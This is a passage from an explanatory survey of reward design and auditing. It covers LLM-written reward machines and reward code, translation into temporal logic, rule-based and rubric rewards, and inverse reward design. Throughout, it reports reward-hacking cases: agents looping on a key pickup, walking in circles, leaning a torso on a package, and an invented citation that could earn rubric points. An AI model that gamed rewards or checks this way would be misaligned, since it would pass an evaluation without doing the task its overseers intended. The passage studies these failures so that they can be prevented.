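The six failures in the first row were malformed machines, for example ones with two possible next states for the same input, which software can detect. In the last row, 30 of the 33 failures came from three robot tasks whose steps can happen in more than one order. These success rates are high given how often specialists made mistakes in the translation studies, though the tasks were different. But the test requires an expert's machine for comparison, and a designer who had one would not need the language model. The policies in the detector experiments also trained on the experts'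 machines.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write the machine and the code of its labelling function. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could step in. For several tasks, including one set in a world like Minecraft, nobody had to. The cases where someone did are more informative:

- In a task with a key and a locked door, the machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key after picking it up.
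- In a maze of rooms, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards for the agent to learn from.
- In robot tasks, the reward values led the robot to grasp an object and never move it.

The missing transition is the same kind of omission as in the abandoned cup example, but here a person noticed it. The corrected machine subtracts 0.1 for losing the key, which cancels the 0.1 for picking it up. Without that penalty, an agent could have earned reward by repeatedly picking up and losing the key, much as the boat did by circling in the lagoon.

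Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that the best policy still completes the task if no cycle has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything an agent can earn without finishing. A program can check a small machine for cycles with a positive total. But the argument applies only to the best policy, and the robots that held on to their objects had learned a worse one.

The researchers also generated machines for 1,000 more tasks without human correction, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better, and one model was better at writing the machine than its labelling code. The labelling function therefore remains a likely source of errors when it is ordinary code.

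### English into temporal logic

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into LTL. Each model made five attempts per requirement, and the researchers graded all 450 formulas by hand. They wrote their own translations first but used them only as guides, because an English sentence often has several reasonable formal readings. They conclude that current models are becoming useful assistants for this work. They also describe an earlier system for a related logic that reached 46.4% accuracy after special training, and a general model prompted with a few examples that reached 2%.

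One of their measures, pass@k, can mislead an auditor. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is

```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct formulas out of five, pass@1 is 40% but pass@3 is 90%. The higher figure helps only if someone can tell which of the three formulas is right, and that is the task people found so hard in the capture-the-flag experiments.

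Newcomb and Ochoa suggest two aids for people who don't know temporal logic. The model that wrote the formula explains which phrase of the requirement each part represents, and a separate tool draws the formula as a timeline. The timeline is safer because it comes from the formula itself, while the model's explanation may describe what the formula was supposed to mean instead of what it actually means.

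They also measure how often a model's attempts agree. Disagreement is a warning that a requirement may be ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence because all five attempts may contain the same mistake.

### Reward code written by a language model

Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write several reward functions for a robot task, trains a policy on each, and has the model improve the best function. The model's feedback from training consists only of numbers, such as the success rate and the average of each reward term. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds video feedback. Its system splits the instruction into subtasks, and GPT-5 uses video of the trained robot to score each subtask and revise the reward code.

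In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it to a target while keeping contact. An early policy succeeded every time by leaning its torso against the package. Its alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction, was only 0.30 out of 1. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and changed the code. The old reward could be partly satisfied by one hand, while the new code multiplies the reward for moving the package by

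```python
bilateral_contact = min(left_contact, right_contact)
```

If the left hand touches the package fully and the right hand not at all, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0, so the robot earns nothing for moving the package. Later versions raised the alignment score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the averages were:

| Who wrote the reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
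| People (the benchmark's own reward) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The repair is easy to read, but the system found the problem by analyzing the behavior of a trained policy. A full search on a humanoid task trains 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. The alignment scores also came from a language model, GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy, so both the system and its evaluation could fail to detect a trick that looks right on video.

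Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied errors in reward code for small grid tasks. In a task with a key and a door, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. If the reward for finishing the task is 1, then 50 steps forward give the same reward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. A reader could have found this loophole with one multiplication. Other functions matched action numbers to the wrong actions, an error that a reader could find only by checking the environment's documentation.

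The quality of the generated code varied greatly between attempts. In an experiment with five generated functions and five training runs for each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on the key-and-door task. Approving one function is therefore little evidence about the quality of the next one from the same prompt.

To fix these errors, Wang and colleagues trained briefly, ran automatic checks and sent the results back to the model. This raised success from 58% to 98% on the key-and-door task, and from 31% to 87% in a maze of rooms. But the later prompts also contained a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. When the researchers gave both versions the same information, none of six comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from the feedback. A good description of the environment may prevent many of these errors.

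One of the automatic checks reported possible reward hacking whenever the reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The check reported possible hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Scores split into named criteria

For language models, designers often divide a learned judgment into parts with names. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this for refusals at OpenAI. They wrote propositions about an answer, such as that it apologises or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each is true, and a linear formula adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model:

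```
total = reward model's score + w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn
```

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities and w1 to wn are weights. The researchers fitted the weights to sets of example answers with a known order from best to worst. Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the weights are 0.5 for an apology, 1 for declining, −1.5 for judging the user and −4 for giving harmful details:

| Answer | Reward model | Criteria | Total |
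|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1 | 2.0 |
| Apologises, declines and lectures | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives the harmful details | 3.0 | −4 | −1.0 |

An auditor can see from the weights what the designers value and how they trade one criterion off against another, and would spot a sign error at once. But the weights don't guarantee that answers will always rank as they do in the table. If the reward model gave a harmful answer a score of 7, that answer's total would be 3.0 and it would beat the polite refusal. To know whether a penalty of 4 is enough, an auditor needs to know the range of the reward model's scores, and nobody can read the reward model.

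A criterion with a large weight can have little influence. Suppose one criterion has a weight of 5 and 99% of answers meet it, while another has a weight of 1 and half of them meet it. The standard deviation that each adds to the total is w·√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of answers that meet the criterion, which is about 0.5 for both. If every answer meets a criterion, it has no effect on which answers training reinforces, whatever its weight. An auditor should therefore examine the weights together with how answers from the current policy score on each criterion.

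In Mu and colleagues' tests, the method had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. This score combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals. It measures the behaviour of the trained models, so it doesn't show that the reward was easier to audit.

Rubrics extend the idea from refusals to almost any task, often with separate criteria for each prompt. A medical rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care and subtract 3 for naming a wrong dose. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. One adds up the points by formula, and the other has a judge model read the whole rubric and return one score. The judge's score worked better in the paper's medical tests, but it leaves an auditor no formula to read.

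The criteria are readable in both cases, and a missing one is easier to notice in a list than in a network's weights. However, the judge can misapply a criterion, which can create loopholes. If a rubric rewards citing evidence, an invented citation may earn the points unless the judge looks it up. An auditor can test each criterion separately with answers that only appear to meet it, which is easier than testing a single score for overall quality.

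Some reward models produce the separate scores themselves. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 19 outputs for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A second network uses the prompt to set the weight of each score, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a question about cooking. An auditor can inspect the weights for any one prompt but has no fixed list of weights to approve. The scores also reflect what the training ratings measured, which may not match their names. If raters mistook confident answers for correct ones, the "correctness" score will partly measure confidence.

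### Treating a written reward as evidence

Each of these methods trains the agent to maximise the finished reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The paper assumes that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so the reward may not be reliable evidence of what they want in other environments.

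In their setting, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that a robot crosses. Let w be the true weights, v the written weights and M the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that the designer writes v is

```
P(v | w, M)  ∝  exp( β · E[ w · φ(run) ] )
```

where φ(run) lists the features of a run, and the average E is over runs of the policy that v produces in M. The number β says how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w.

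The main example is a robot that has to reach a target. The designer thinks of dirt paths and grass but forgets that the robot may one day meet lava. Suppose the designer has two rewards to choose from, with β = 1. Reward A leads the robot along six squares of dirt, and reward B leads it across four squares of grass. The designer writes A.

| Possible true weights | True value of A's route | True value of B's route | Probability of writing A |
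|---|---|---|---|
| dirt −1, grass −3, lava 0 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |
| dirt −1, grass −3, lava −10 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |
| dirt −1, grass −1, lava 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |
| dirt −1, grass −1, lava −10 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |

If all four were equally likely at first, the choice of A raises the probability that the designer dislikes grass from 50% to 89%. The probability that lava is dangerous stays at 50%, because neither route contains lava.

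Suppose the robot now has to choose between a direct route with four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour with ten squares of dirt. If the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximizes the written reward drives through the lava. A cautious robot compares each route's worst score under the weights that remain plausible. These scores are −24 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so it takes the detour. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated grids, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward.

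An auditor can read the written reward, the list of features and, in a small problem like this one, the probabilities. If the probabilities for a weight have not changed, the designer's choice gave no information about that weight. Checking for this could warn a designer about lava before the robot meets any. The fault that Booth and colleagues found in experts' rewards is harder to handle, because those rewards often failed in the environment the designers were working on. The formula assumes that rewards work well in that environment, unless β is low enough to allow for such mistakes.

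The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless new carpet, because the designer's choice of reward gave no information about carpets either. In larger problems, the calculation has to compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

The method could stop the robot from abandoning the cup, even if nobody spots the loophole. Suppose the designer wrote the coffee reward for a robot without an arm, and the list of features includes "puts the cup down". No run in the designer's environment has that feature, so its weight remains uncertain, and a cautious robot keeps hold of the cup. If the list omits the feature, the method can't represent uncertainty about its weight, and the robot leaves the cup on the floor.
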